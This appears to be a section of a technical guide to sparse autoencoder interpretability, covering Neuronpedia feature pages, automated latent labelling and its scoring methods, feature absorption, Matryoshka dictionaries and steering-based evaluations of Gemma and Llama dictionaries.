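| Token | Vector in the output matrix | Score on the page | Score including a later layer |
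|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1.2, 0.9, 0.3) | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| cat | (0.9, −0.2, 1.1) | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| the | (0.1, 0, 0.9) | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Webber | (−0.6, −0.2, 0.5) | −0.60 | 0.20 |

These scores are per unit of activation. At an activation of 2, the latent adds 3.0 to the logit of "dogs" and 1.2 to that of "cat". Probabilities depend on the exponential of the logits, so this difference of 1.8 makes "dogs" e^1.8, or about six, times more likely relative to "cat". At an activation of 1, the factor is about 2.5.

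The calculation leaves out the effects of later layers. Gemma 2 2B has nine more layers after layer 16, and each can change its output in response to the latent's direction. Suppose one of them adds (−0.5, 0, 1) to the residual stream for every unit of the latent's activation. The total change is then (0.3, 0.6, 1), which gives the scores in the last column. "Cat" now scores slightly higher than "dogs", but the page would still list "dogs" first. Attention in later layers can also carry information from this token to later tokens, and the list doesn't cover the predictions made at those tokens.

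This problem is worse for early layers. Latent 16204 in a layer 2 dictionary has a label about URLs, and the top token on its Neuronpedia page is "www", with a score of 1.97. The token fits the label, but 23 layers still follow, so the token list is fairly weak evidence of what the latent does to the model's output. *Query Lens*, a 2026 paper, extends the logit lens to include effects that pass through later parts of the model. It also uses the encoder to find the input tokens that activate a latent. With both additions, the method found coherent groups of tokens for some latents that had seemed uninterpretable.

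The product also leaves out normalisation. The model rescales the residual stream before applying the output matrix, so the real change in the logits depends on everything else in the stream at that token. Scores from different models aren't comparable either. On Neuronpedia, a Llama Scope latent with a label about sources of information has "sources" as its top token, with a score of 0.15. That is a tenth of the dog latent's top score, but the latent's effect isn't necessarily a tenth as large.

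The token lists describe a latent's outputs, while the example texts describe its inputs. Latent 9435 in a layer 12 dictionary has a label about San Francisco and its surroundings, but its promoted tokens on Neuronpedia include "Sanford" and "Sanctions" as well as "San". Tokens with similar spellings may have similar vectors in the output matrix, in which case "Sanctions" is listed because it starts with "San". Each list also has only ten of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, which may be too few to show that a latent slightly raises the probability of every capitalised word.

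### The label, similar latents and the test box

The dog latent's page shows the name of the labelling method and the language model that wrote the label, GPT-4o mini, next to the label. A page can have several labels. The colon latent has three, ranging from "sections related to system specifications and job details" to "details and labels". Users can vote on labels or add their own.

The page can also list the latents whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to this one's. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1, so a value near 1 means they are nearly the same. The list is a quick way to find overlapping latents, such as several that all respond to dogs.

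The test box runs the model and the encoder on any text the user enters and shows the activation on each token. To check whether the dog latent represents the animal or the English word, the user could try a Spanish sentence about dogs, a paragraph about wolves, and a recipe for hot dogs. A page of English texts about pets can't distinguish the two possibilities.

### What a page depends on

The same latent's page could look noticeably different if the software had used a different text collection. The collections also vary a lot in size. The table compares the dog page with the Llama Scope page above and a Neuronpedia page from Gemma Scope 2.

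| Suite and model | Text collection | Prompts | Tokens per prompt | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 36,864 | 128 | 4.7 million |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama | 24,576 | 128 | 3.1 million |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 27B | The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 392,802 | 256 | 100.6 million |

Something that occurs once in a million tokens will appear about five times in the first collection, three times in the second and a hundred times in the third. In the older suites, a latent for it might have an almost empty page, or one where most of the examples are weak activations on something else. A latent that tracks something over several pages of text also cannot fire as it normally would in prompts of 128 tokens.

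The collection also has to suit the model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, made pages for a small OpenAI model trained only on Python code. Ordinary Python datasets contain comments, variable names and strings with words the model had never seen, and the top examples made no sense. Simplifying the code to remove or replace those words made the pages easier to interpret.

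Each page is also specific to one dictionary. The dog page uses the one with an L0 of 78, and latent 16155 is different in a dictionary of the same width with another L0. The configuration panel gives the dictionary's exact name, but it incorrectly lists the Pile as the dictionary's own dataset, although Lieberum and colleagues used text like Gemma 1's pretraining data.

### Searching for latents

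Someone who wants to find a latent for a given concept can search by label or by text.

A label search compares the meaning of the query with the meanings of the stored labels, so a search for "puppies" can find a label about dogs. According to the documentation for Neuronpedia's code, people who run their own copy of the site need an OpenAI key for this search, presumably because an OpenAI model turns the query into a vector. Label search is fast and works for any dictionary with labels. It can't find an unlabelled latent, such as latent 2 in the Gemma 3 27B dictionary from the table, and it finds a badly labelled one only by chance.

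A search by text (the site calls it "search via inference") runs the user's text through the model and its dictionaries and returns the latents with the highest activations, without using labels. Another version lists the top latents for each token. Some of the strongest latents may fire on a great deal of text, and the page for a dictionary, such as Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 2-gemmascope-mlp-16k*, has a density filter that can exclude latents that do.

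The two searches work well together. A text search over several sentences about dogs finds candidate latents that fire on those sentences, and a label search may add others that the sentences missed. Users can comment on latents, bookmark them and save them to public lists. The dog latent, for example, is in a list called "dogs".

Neuronpedia stores the results of text searches and steering, so a shared link loads without running the model again. Other users need the link to see these results. The site doesn't store one-off tests from the test box.

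### Steering, data and attribution graphs

A button next to the test box opens the steering tool, which shows the replies of the normal and the steered model side by side. Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide describes three methods. Let d be a direction of length 1, and suppose that the model's activation currently has a component of 3 along d. With a strength of 2:

- Simple addition, the default, adds 2 and gives 5.
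- Orthogonal decomposition multiplies the component by 2 and gives 6. A strength of 0 would remove it completely.
- A projection cap limits the component to 2.

The same strength can therefore mean very different things, so anyone who reports a steering result needs to give the method too. Another setting multiplies all the strengths. The guide's sample request has a strength of 38.5 and a multiplier of 4.

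Programs can use most of these functions through an API, which limits steering to 240 requests an hour. The data for a single page is available in JSON, and researchers who need millions of latents can download bulk exports.

The site also has a viewer for attribution graphs, which Anthropic released with Decode Research in May 2025. Each graph covers one prompt. Its nodes include the transcoder latents active on each token, and its links show the estimated contribution of each latent to later latents and to the predicted next token. Users can select a node to see its feature page, and group related nodes under one name. A later Neuronpedia update lets them steer a node or a whole group to check whether the output changes as expected from the graph. Since people mostly interpret a graph through its node labels, their interpretation also depends on the quality of the feature pages.

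### From a game to a database

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the individual neurons of GPT-2 Small. It soon became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players wrote explanations of neurons, and a language model scored them. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

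But the game was useful for only one narrow research question. In early 2024, Lin closed it and turned the site into a platform for SAE research, with guidance from Joseph Bloom, who had just released the GPT-2 Small dictionaries. The API followed in March 2024.

Lin published the site's code on 31 March 2025, along with more than 4 terabytes of data. At that point the data covered 11 models and included over 60 million latents and similar units, over 50 million labels and over 3 billion activations. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own model and dictionaries.

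In October 2026, Neuronpedia's home page advertised a search over 50 million latents and other vectors. This is less than the 2025 total, perhaps because not every latent has a label to search. The figure is probably a rough minimum, since the home page had the same one in December 2025, before several of the newer releases. The page lists the Long Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic among the site's supporters.

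Neuronpedia now also hosts tools that don't involve SAEs, and in November 2026 it returned to its original subject, neurons. A post that month on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced pages for 8.6 million of them, with 1.3 million explanations from the community.

### Pages without live tools, and other viewers

Stored pages are cheap to host, but the test box, text search and steering all need a server that runs the model. Several releases therefore have pages without these live tools. In June 2026, users could browse the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries on the site, but the page had a notice that inference was not enabled and that users could ask the team to enable it. Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-1b* page had a similar notice in May 2026, even though Google had trained a full set of dictionaries for that model. For these models, a user who doubts a label has to download the weights and run the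 test on their own computer.

Most public viewers have similar pages because they follow the layout of Anthropic's 2023 browser. Callum McDougall, an interpretability researcher, wrote an open version called SAEVis, which Decode Research adapted into SAEDashboard. Anthropic's browser covers a one-layer model. No later layers can change a latent's effect on the output, so the browser's token lists describe that effect more completely than the lists for Gemma do.

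Some kinds of unit need a different page. OpenMOSS, the group behind Llama Scope, trains units that describe attention, called LORSA. Lin and colleagues explain that a LORSA page also has to show which earlier tokens the unit was attending to when it fired, because highlighting the token where it fired shows only part of what the unit does. In OpenAI's Python model, negative activations carry meaning as well as positive ones, so each page has two sets of examples and two labels. One unit responds to the keyword "for" when positive and to the function "sorted" when negative.

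Hosted viewers can also disappear. Goodfire launched a desktop interface for exploring and steering Llama 3 8B with SAEs, but has since deprecated both the interface and its API, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

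## How are automated labels written and scored?

The usual method for labelling latents comes from earlier work on neurons. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Most SAE pipelines still follow the same three steps: researchers collect texts on which a latent fires, have a language model describe what those texts have in common, and then check whether a model can use the description to predict where the latent fires.

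### From examples to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) published an open version of this pipeline for SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They begin by running 10 million tokens of web text through the model and recording where each latent fires. Latents that never fire get no label. In the 131,072-latent dictionaries they used for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of latents per layer never fired on this text. Only 1% never fired on the Pile, which is closer to the dictionaries' training data, so a latent may lack a label because of the choice of text.

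For each remaining latent, the newer pipeline, from EleutherAI, selects 40 passages of 32 tokens. It keeps each passage as running text, puts markers around the tokens on which the latent fires, and lists the activation strengths after the passage. Bills and colleagues had listed the tokens one per line, with the activation next to each. EleutherAI's prompt also contains a few solved examples. In one, the marked phrases include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the correct answer is that the latent represents common idioms in positive text. The labelling model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, returns one short description.

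The choice of passages affects the label considerably. Bills and colleagues used the 20 strongest examples out of 50,000 texts, but strong examples can make a label too narrow. For one Gemma latent, Paulo and colleagues got a label about buffers when they used only the strongest examples. Examples from the whole activation range showed that the latent also fires on "buff" and "Buffy", and the revised label raised accuracy on one test from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, the strongest examples led to a label about food and leftovers, with an accuracy of 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles, with an accuracy of 0.54. Across more than 500 latents, sampling from the whole range worked slightly better on average.

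Other changes to the prompt made less difference. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 40 raised the median accuracy from 0.71 to 0.74, but using 60 didn't help further. Asking the model to reason step by step had no significant benefit. In a newer approach, the labelling model runs its own experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes several hypotheses about a Gemma 2 2B latent, tests and refines them, and ranks the results.

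### Simulation scores

Bills and colleagues scored each label by simulation. They gave GPT-4 the label and a text, and it predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Most labels scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had a score of at least 0.8. Part of the problem was that the neurons themselves were hard to describe. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that the average score in layer 10 rose from 0.147 to 0.718 when the researchers searched for directions that were easy to describe. This gave some reason to expect that SAE directions would also be easier to label.

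Simulation tends to reward labels that are too broad. *Open source automated interpretability for sparse autoencoder features*, a post from EleutherAI, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its label is "the word stop", and the test has 100 tokens in which "stop" appears five times, always after "don't" or "won't". The label predicts all five firings, and the correlation is 1. Adding 100 tokens with five uses of "stop" after other words would make half of the predicted firings wrong and lower the correlation to 0.70. But 100 tokens of random text would probably not contain "stop", so adding those instead would leave the score close to 1.

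### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues wanted tests that require less computation and include text on which the latent doesn't fire. In detection, the scoring model receives the label and five passages, and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in each passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens fit the label. The test set for each latent has 100 firing passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-firing ones. With a randomly assigned label, the model classifies about half of the passages correctly.

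The table gives each score's estimated cost, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model for all but the embedding scores, which use a much smaller model. It also shows how well each score agreed with human ratings of 81 labels on a four-point scale.

| Method | What the scoring model does | Cost per 100,000 latents | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on each token | $3,600–18,700 | 0.60 |
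| Fuzzing | Judges marked tokens | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Judges whole passages | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Compares the label and each passage as vectors | $50 | 0.32 |

With only 81 labels, the difference between fuzzing and detection could be due to chance. Even the cheap tests cost far more than writing the labels. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a million labels would cost $200 to write and about $5,900 to score by detection.

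The same label can receive very different scores from different scoring methods. The label for one Gemma 2 9B latent describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scores 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scoring model can easily tell whether the marked word is such a verb, but only 0.43 on detection, because many passages contain linking verbs on which the latent doesn't fire. Another latent's label, which describes URLs containing query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, which requires the scoring model to predict exactly which parts of the URL activate the latent.

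Random non-firing passages are also easy to reject, for the same reason as in the "stop" example. A stricter test uses passages on which a similar latent fires. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes up to 50 of these per latent, along with 50 random ones. It also draws the test passages from different articles than the labelling examples. Two models from different companies score each other's labels.

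Scoring each latent separately can still miss a problem that involves two of them. If two latents divide mathematical terms between them arbitrarily, each may look coherent and get a plausible label about mathematics. *DECODE* (2026) calls this incoherent splitting. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes testing latents without any label. In one version, intruder detection, the scorer has to find the passage that doesn't belong among several that activate the latent. This tests whether a latent has a recognisable pattern separately from whether someone described it well.

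### What a balanced score hides

Detection tests have equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, which is very different from ordinary text. Suppose that a scoring model uses a label to sort 90% of both kinds correctly, and that the latent fires in one passage per 1,000. In a million passages:

- The latent fires in 1,000, and the model picks out 900 of these.
- The latent doesn't fire in the other 999,000, but the model picks out 10% of them, or 99,900.

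The model flags 100,800 passages, but the latent fires in only 900 of them, or 0.9%. The same label would have scored 90% accuracy in the balanced test.

The balanced score also doesn't determine this percentage. All four labels in the next table have a balanced score of 90%.

| Firing passages sorted correctly | Non-firing passages sorted correctly | Share of picked passages in which the latent fires |
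|---|---|---|
| 99% | 81% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 81% | 99% | 7.5% |
| 80.1% | 99.9% | 44.5% |

For rare latents, the result depends almost entirely on how often the scoring model wrongly picks non-firing passages, and 100 non-firing passages are too few to measure that rate. Even if the model makes no mistakes on them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, only about 3.2% of the passages it picked would contain a firing, even if it found every firing passage.

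The dog latent from the previous section fires on 0.114% of tokens. If its firings were spread evenly, it would fire in about 3.6% of 32-token passages. Suppose predictions made from its label were 90% accurate both for passages where it fires and for passages where it doesn't. Only about a quarter of the predicted firings would then be correct. The firings are probably clustered in texts about dogs, which would lower the share of passages where the latent fires, and with it the fraction of predicted firings that are correct.

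This matters most to people who use a label to predict which texts will activate a latent. Someone who has already seen the latent fire mainly needs the label to be accurate for passages that activate it, even weakly. Publishing the two accuracy rates separately would help both kinds of user.

### Labels based on a latent's output

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test whether a label describes the text that activates a latent. They don't test how the latent affects the model's output, which matters for steering. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons against both activations and causal effects. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little causal effect on the concepts in their labels.

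Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma 2 9B latent that makes the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score is only 0.6. The researchers therefore wrote labels based on how the model's next-token probabilities changed when they strengthened a latent. They scored each label by how much more likely a second model considered it after reading text generated with the latent strengthened than after reading normal text. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than latents with high ones. Some latents that look uninterpretable may therefore need a different kind of label.

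*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of writing labels from a latent's output. VocabProj finds the tokens the latent promotes and suppresses, much as the feature pages do, and gives the labelling model the top 50 of each. TokenChange sets the latent to a high value while the model runs on 32 random text snippets, and records which tokens' logits change most. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes the effects of later layers.

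They compared these labels with Neuronpedia's existing ones, which GPT-4o mini had written from activating examples. Each label had to pass two tests:

- **Input:** Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the latent according to the label, and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the average activation was higher on the first five.
- **Output:** The researchers steered the model with this latent and with two random ones. A judge model then had to identify which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

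For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia's labels passed the input test about 57% of the time and the output test 49% of the time. VocabProj labels passed the output test 57% of the time, and TokenChange labels 55%. Giving the labelling model both the activating examples and the VocabProj tokens raised the pass rate on the input test to 67%. The input test is fairly lenient, since any difference in the right direction counts, so Neuronpedia's 57% is unimpressive for the labels most visitors see.

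Combining both kinds of evidence can also reveal what a latent does. For example, one latent fires on text about business and competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels by hand for 100 Gemma Scope latents whose labels passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41 cases, the output label added another aspect or a more general concept in 46, and the two had no clear relation in 13.

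Output-based labels don't need activating examples, so they can also help with latents that seem never to fire. The researchers used these labels and token lists to build test prompts for latents that Neuronpedia's data showed as dead. The prompts activated 62% of those in the residual stream but only 9% in the MLPs. Many of the successful prompts consisted of only a start-of-text marker and one other token, so this doesn't show that the latents matter in ordinary text.

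The method can only describe effects that show up as particular words, so it may miss a latent that tracks a token's position. VocabProj also works worse in early layers, as do the token lists on feature pages.

### What the suites' own ratings found

The trainers of the large suites each measured interpretability differently, so their results can't be used to rank the suites.

For Llama Scope, He and colleagues sampled 768 latents from three layers, half from their TopK dictionaries and half from ordinary ReLU ones. GPT-4o read the 20 strongest examples for each latent, wrote a description, and rated the pattern from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). The two kinds of dictionary had similar ratings. The researchers then checked some of the latents by hand and found about 10% uninterpretable. They didn't distinguish between ratings of 2 to 5 because the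 differences were hard to judge, so the remaining 90% includes latents with only a loose theme. The ratings also cover only strong activations, and weaker ones could be less coherent.

In the JumpReLU study, whose results Google reused for the first Gemma Scope, five human raters judged 405 latents from 81 Gemma 2 9B dictionaries without knowing which type of SAE each came from. They saw examples from the full activation range and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the latent was mostly about one thing. JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs got similar ratings, but with 135 latents per design, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

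The same study used Gemini Flash to write labels for 1,000 latents in each of 154 dictionaries, then to predict activations from those labels. JumpReLU scored slightly higher than Gated on average. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the labels, though without access to the real activations at that stage. The scores therefore measure how well a label summarises known examples, and may overstate how well it fits new ones.

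For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues replaced human raters with a test much like detection. In residual-stream dictionaries for the 1B base model, latents that fire often were slightly less interpretable. Width and L0 had little effect on the scores. However, Paulo and colleagues found a small advantage for wider dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B, where the median detection score was 0.74 for 131,072 latents and 0.70 for 16,384.

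### Which labels are on Neuronpedia?

Neuronpedia's labels come from several prompts and many models. The main prompt for the older suites was *oai_token-act-pair*, which Johnny Lin adapted from OpenAI's code for labeling neurons. GPT-4o mini generated the automatic labels on the pages for Llama Scope and an older Pythia suite using this prompt. EleutherAI also contributed labels for several Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries.

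According to Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, the site needed a new prompt because some latents respond to many different tokens but always predict the same thing next, a pattern missed by a prompt focused on the activating token. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled one such latent "citation numbers" using the old prompt. The new prompt also listed the token after each peak activation, which was always "8", and produced the label "say 8".

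Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* is this newer prompt. It shows the labelling model 24 tokens around each peak, the most strongly activating tokens, the tokens that follow them, and the latent's ten most promoted tokens. It also asks for a very short answer, so a label that used to take 23 words became "sounds". Lin acknowledges that the prompt might miss subtle patterns that extend over longer texts. The site has several other versions:

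- Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* adds the promoted tokens to the original OpenAI-style prompt.
- Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* is the newer prompt without the promoted tokens.
- Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* has fewer instructions and examples and is meant for more capable models, from Gemini 2.0 Flash upwards.

Gemma Scope 2 pages seem to use one of the newer prompts. One of these Neuronpedia pages shows the labelling model's rough reasoning, which mentions the promoted tokens, the tokens after each peak, and a length limit of 3 to 20 words.

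The choice of labeling model can matter as much as the prompt. Given the same prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech" for latent 1 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B's first layer. The example text next to both labels contains the word "non-consecutively" in a sentence about a study population.

Neuronpedia doesn't seem to refresh its labels regularly as models improve. In June 2025, Lin ran the new prompt on layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma 2 2B transcoders, which the site's attribution graphs use. Elsewhere, a new label often appears only because a user requested one, and the old label stays on the page. For example, one GPT-2 Small page from 2026 has a GPT-4 Turbo label about personal names or locations and a user-requested GPT-5 label about an NBA player and repeated numerals. Neither has a score, so a visitor has to read the examples or use the test box to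 decide between them.

### How do human-written labels compare?

OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's neuron labels were worse than those written by people. A year later, Paulo and colleagues had a person label 100 latents and found a much smaller difference between human and automated labels. The table shows their median scores.

| Who wrote the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
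| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The human labels were better only on simulation, which requires predicting how strongly each token activates the latent. The comparison used models from 2024, so it doesn't show whether people would still have an advantage over current ones.

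Players of Neuronpedia's earlier labelling game often outscored GPT-4 too, but their comments show they didn't always trust the scores. One complained that GPT's incorrect answer had received more points. Another wrote that the top-scoring label was accurate only because it was so general, and a third preferred someone else's label to their own top-scoring one.

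## When does a label or a feature page mislead?

A label can fit every example on its page and still mislead. The latent may activate on unrelated text, fail to activate on text that fits the label, have little effect on the model's output, or respond to certain words instead of the concept in the label.

### Weak activations

The examples at the top of a page are usually the latent's most consistent ones. Weaker activations can be much less specific, as with the Arabic-script latent described earlier. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) warn that most research on SAEs relies on the strongest examples. They instead measured how often latents were wrong about a word's first letter, which is always known.

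For each letter, they took the Gemma Scope latent that best matched a probe trained to detect that first letter in Gemma 2 2B. In dictionaries with a low L0, these latents rarely fired on words with a different first letter but missed many words that start with the letter. Latents from high-L0 dictionaries missed fewer of those words but fired more often on the wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Latents that look like "starts with L" can therefore have very different error rates in two dictionaries of the same width. These results don't separate weak firings from strong ones, so they don't show how many of the errors a simple threshold would remove.

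### Feature absorption

Latent 6510 in one of the layer 3 dictionaries (16K latents, L0 of 59) looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and misses, is 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't fire on the word "short", even though the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fires instead.

Chanin and colleagues found that latent 1085 had taken over latent 6510's role for the word "short". Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When they prompted the model for the word's first letter and removed one latent at a time, removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer.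 Removing only the part of its direction that doesn't lie along the probe had little effect.

This is feature absorption. The model represents "starts with S" on the word "short", but the dictionary stores that information in a latent that seems to be only about "short". The page for latent 6510 shows only texts on which that latent fires, so readers can't see the problem there.

As in the earlier "snake" example, absorption leaves the reconstruction perfect with one active latent instead of two, so training with a sparsity penalty favours it. The same applies whenever a feature always occurs with a more general one.

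Chanin and colleagues also prove this for intermediate degrees of absorption. Let g be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The number δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

- The general latent has the encoder direction g − δw and the decoder direction g.
- The specific latent has the encoder direction w and the decoder direction w + δg.

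On "short", the activation is g + w. The general latent fires at 1 − δ and the specific one at 1, so the reconstruction is (1 − δ)g + w + δg = g + w for any δ. If p is the share of tokens that are "short" and q the share that are other S-words, the two latents' activations sum to p(2 − δ) + q on average. The L1 penalty therefore falls steadily as δ rises. A penalty on the number of active latents falls only when δ reaches 1 and the general latent stops firing on "short".

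In the proof, features are either absent or at full strength. When the researchers let the strength of the general feature vary in a toy model, absorption was often partial. With the specific feature present, the general latent fired at 0.22 when the general feature was at its full strength of 1, at 0.12 when it was at 0.9, and not at all when it was at 0.75. A weak activation can therefore mean that another latent is representing most of the feature, even if the feature is strong. Filtering out weak activations would remove these cases along with the noise.

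Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is conservative because it includes a token only if none of the general latents activates and one other latent clearly has the largest effect on the answer. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the letter information to a later token. It covers only spelling, so it doesn't measure how often absorption occurs for concepts such as bias or deception, where missed cases would matter more.

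Ordinary feature splitting causes fewer problems. In a layer 0 dictionary, one latent fires on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Each label would be accurate, and a user who wants both can combine them. An absorbing latent is harder to find because its examples suggest only a single word.

### How far Matryoshka dictionaries help

Matryoshka training, described earlier, discourages absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the input reasonably well on their own. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary BatchTopK training on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Both dictionaries had 65,536 latents and an average L0 of 40.

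| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The slightly worse reconstruction is expected, since absorption is an efficient way to reconstruct activations with few latents. Training also took about 50% longer.

The same study gives an example involving meaning as well as spelling, from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily", which now has its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents has both a latent for "Lily" and a general one that still fires on the name.

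Some absorption remains, especially when few latents are active. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, trained Matryoshka dictionaries on text with 30% of the tokens randomly replaced by dots, to break up words that usually occur together. On Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 20, this raised the absorption score (higher means less absorption) from 90.8 to 94.6. At an L0 of 80 or 160, the scores were already about 99, and masking lowered them slightly.

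The first latents are also not guaranteed to be the general ones. *HiPACE* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that they will be, but the argument needs an extra assumption about the data or the training. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that separate training runs may not learn the same useful latents.

Among the large suites, Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, unlike the original Gemma Scope. If a latent in the original suite doesn't fire, that is fairly weak evidence that the model isn't representing the concept.

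### A latent's inputs and its outputs

Most labels describe the texts on which a latent fires, but someone who wants to steer a model needs to know how the latent changes the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both for 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16K latents. They began with the 20 tokens that each latent promotes most according to the logit lens, and computed two scores:

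- The **input score** is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20.
- The **output score** measures how likely the model is to produce one of those 20 next if the latent is strongly amplified after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the model, input scores were mostly high and output scores were close to zero, while the last third had the opposite pattern. Both scores were low in the middle layers.

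Latent 9508 in layer 8 has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It fires on the word "primary" and promotes variants of the same word, so a label based on either its activating tokens or its promoted tokens would probably suggest that steering with it makes the model write about primary things. Steering at medium strength had no clear effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". Latent 8827 in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair, although nothing about hair stood out in the tokens that activate it most.

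A latent with high scores on both can still have a surprising effect. One in layer 18 fires on "contact" and promotes that word, but when steered with it, the model kept writing "lenses".

Arad and colleagues then tested whether the output score could identify good latents for steering. They used 1,000 latents from the instruction-tuned 9B model, each paired with a concept, and rated the steered text for the presence of the concept, fluency and instruction following. Excluding latents with output scores below 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (a factor of about 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (about 1.2). They report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare the filtered latents with another study's lower ratings for unfiltered ones. Excluding a latent also removes its concept from the average, so the filter doesn't help a user whose concept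 has no latent with a high output score.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour were often not the best for steering. Latents whose directions were similar to a probe's tended to work about equally well, possibly because feature splitting had spread one concept over several latents.

### Reading a latent's role from the weights

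In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) estimate a latent's role without example texts. They multiply its encoder direction by the model's input embeddings to find the tokens that should activate it, and use the logit lens to find the tokens it promotes. They also multiply its decoder direction by the weights of the next layer's attention heads to see whether the latent changes which earlier tokens a head attends to, or how much attention the latent's own token receives.

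The promoted tokens meet the researchers' criteria for a coherent group in about 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend on thresholds that the researchers set at the median of one layer. One criterion requires the top tokens to have similar spellings, as "http" and "https" do. A latent for sarcasm would probably fail that criterion, so the other three quarters aren't necessarily meaningless.

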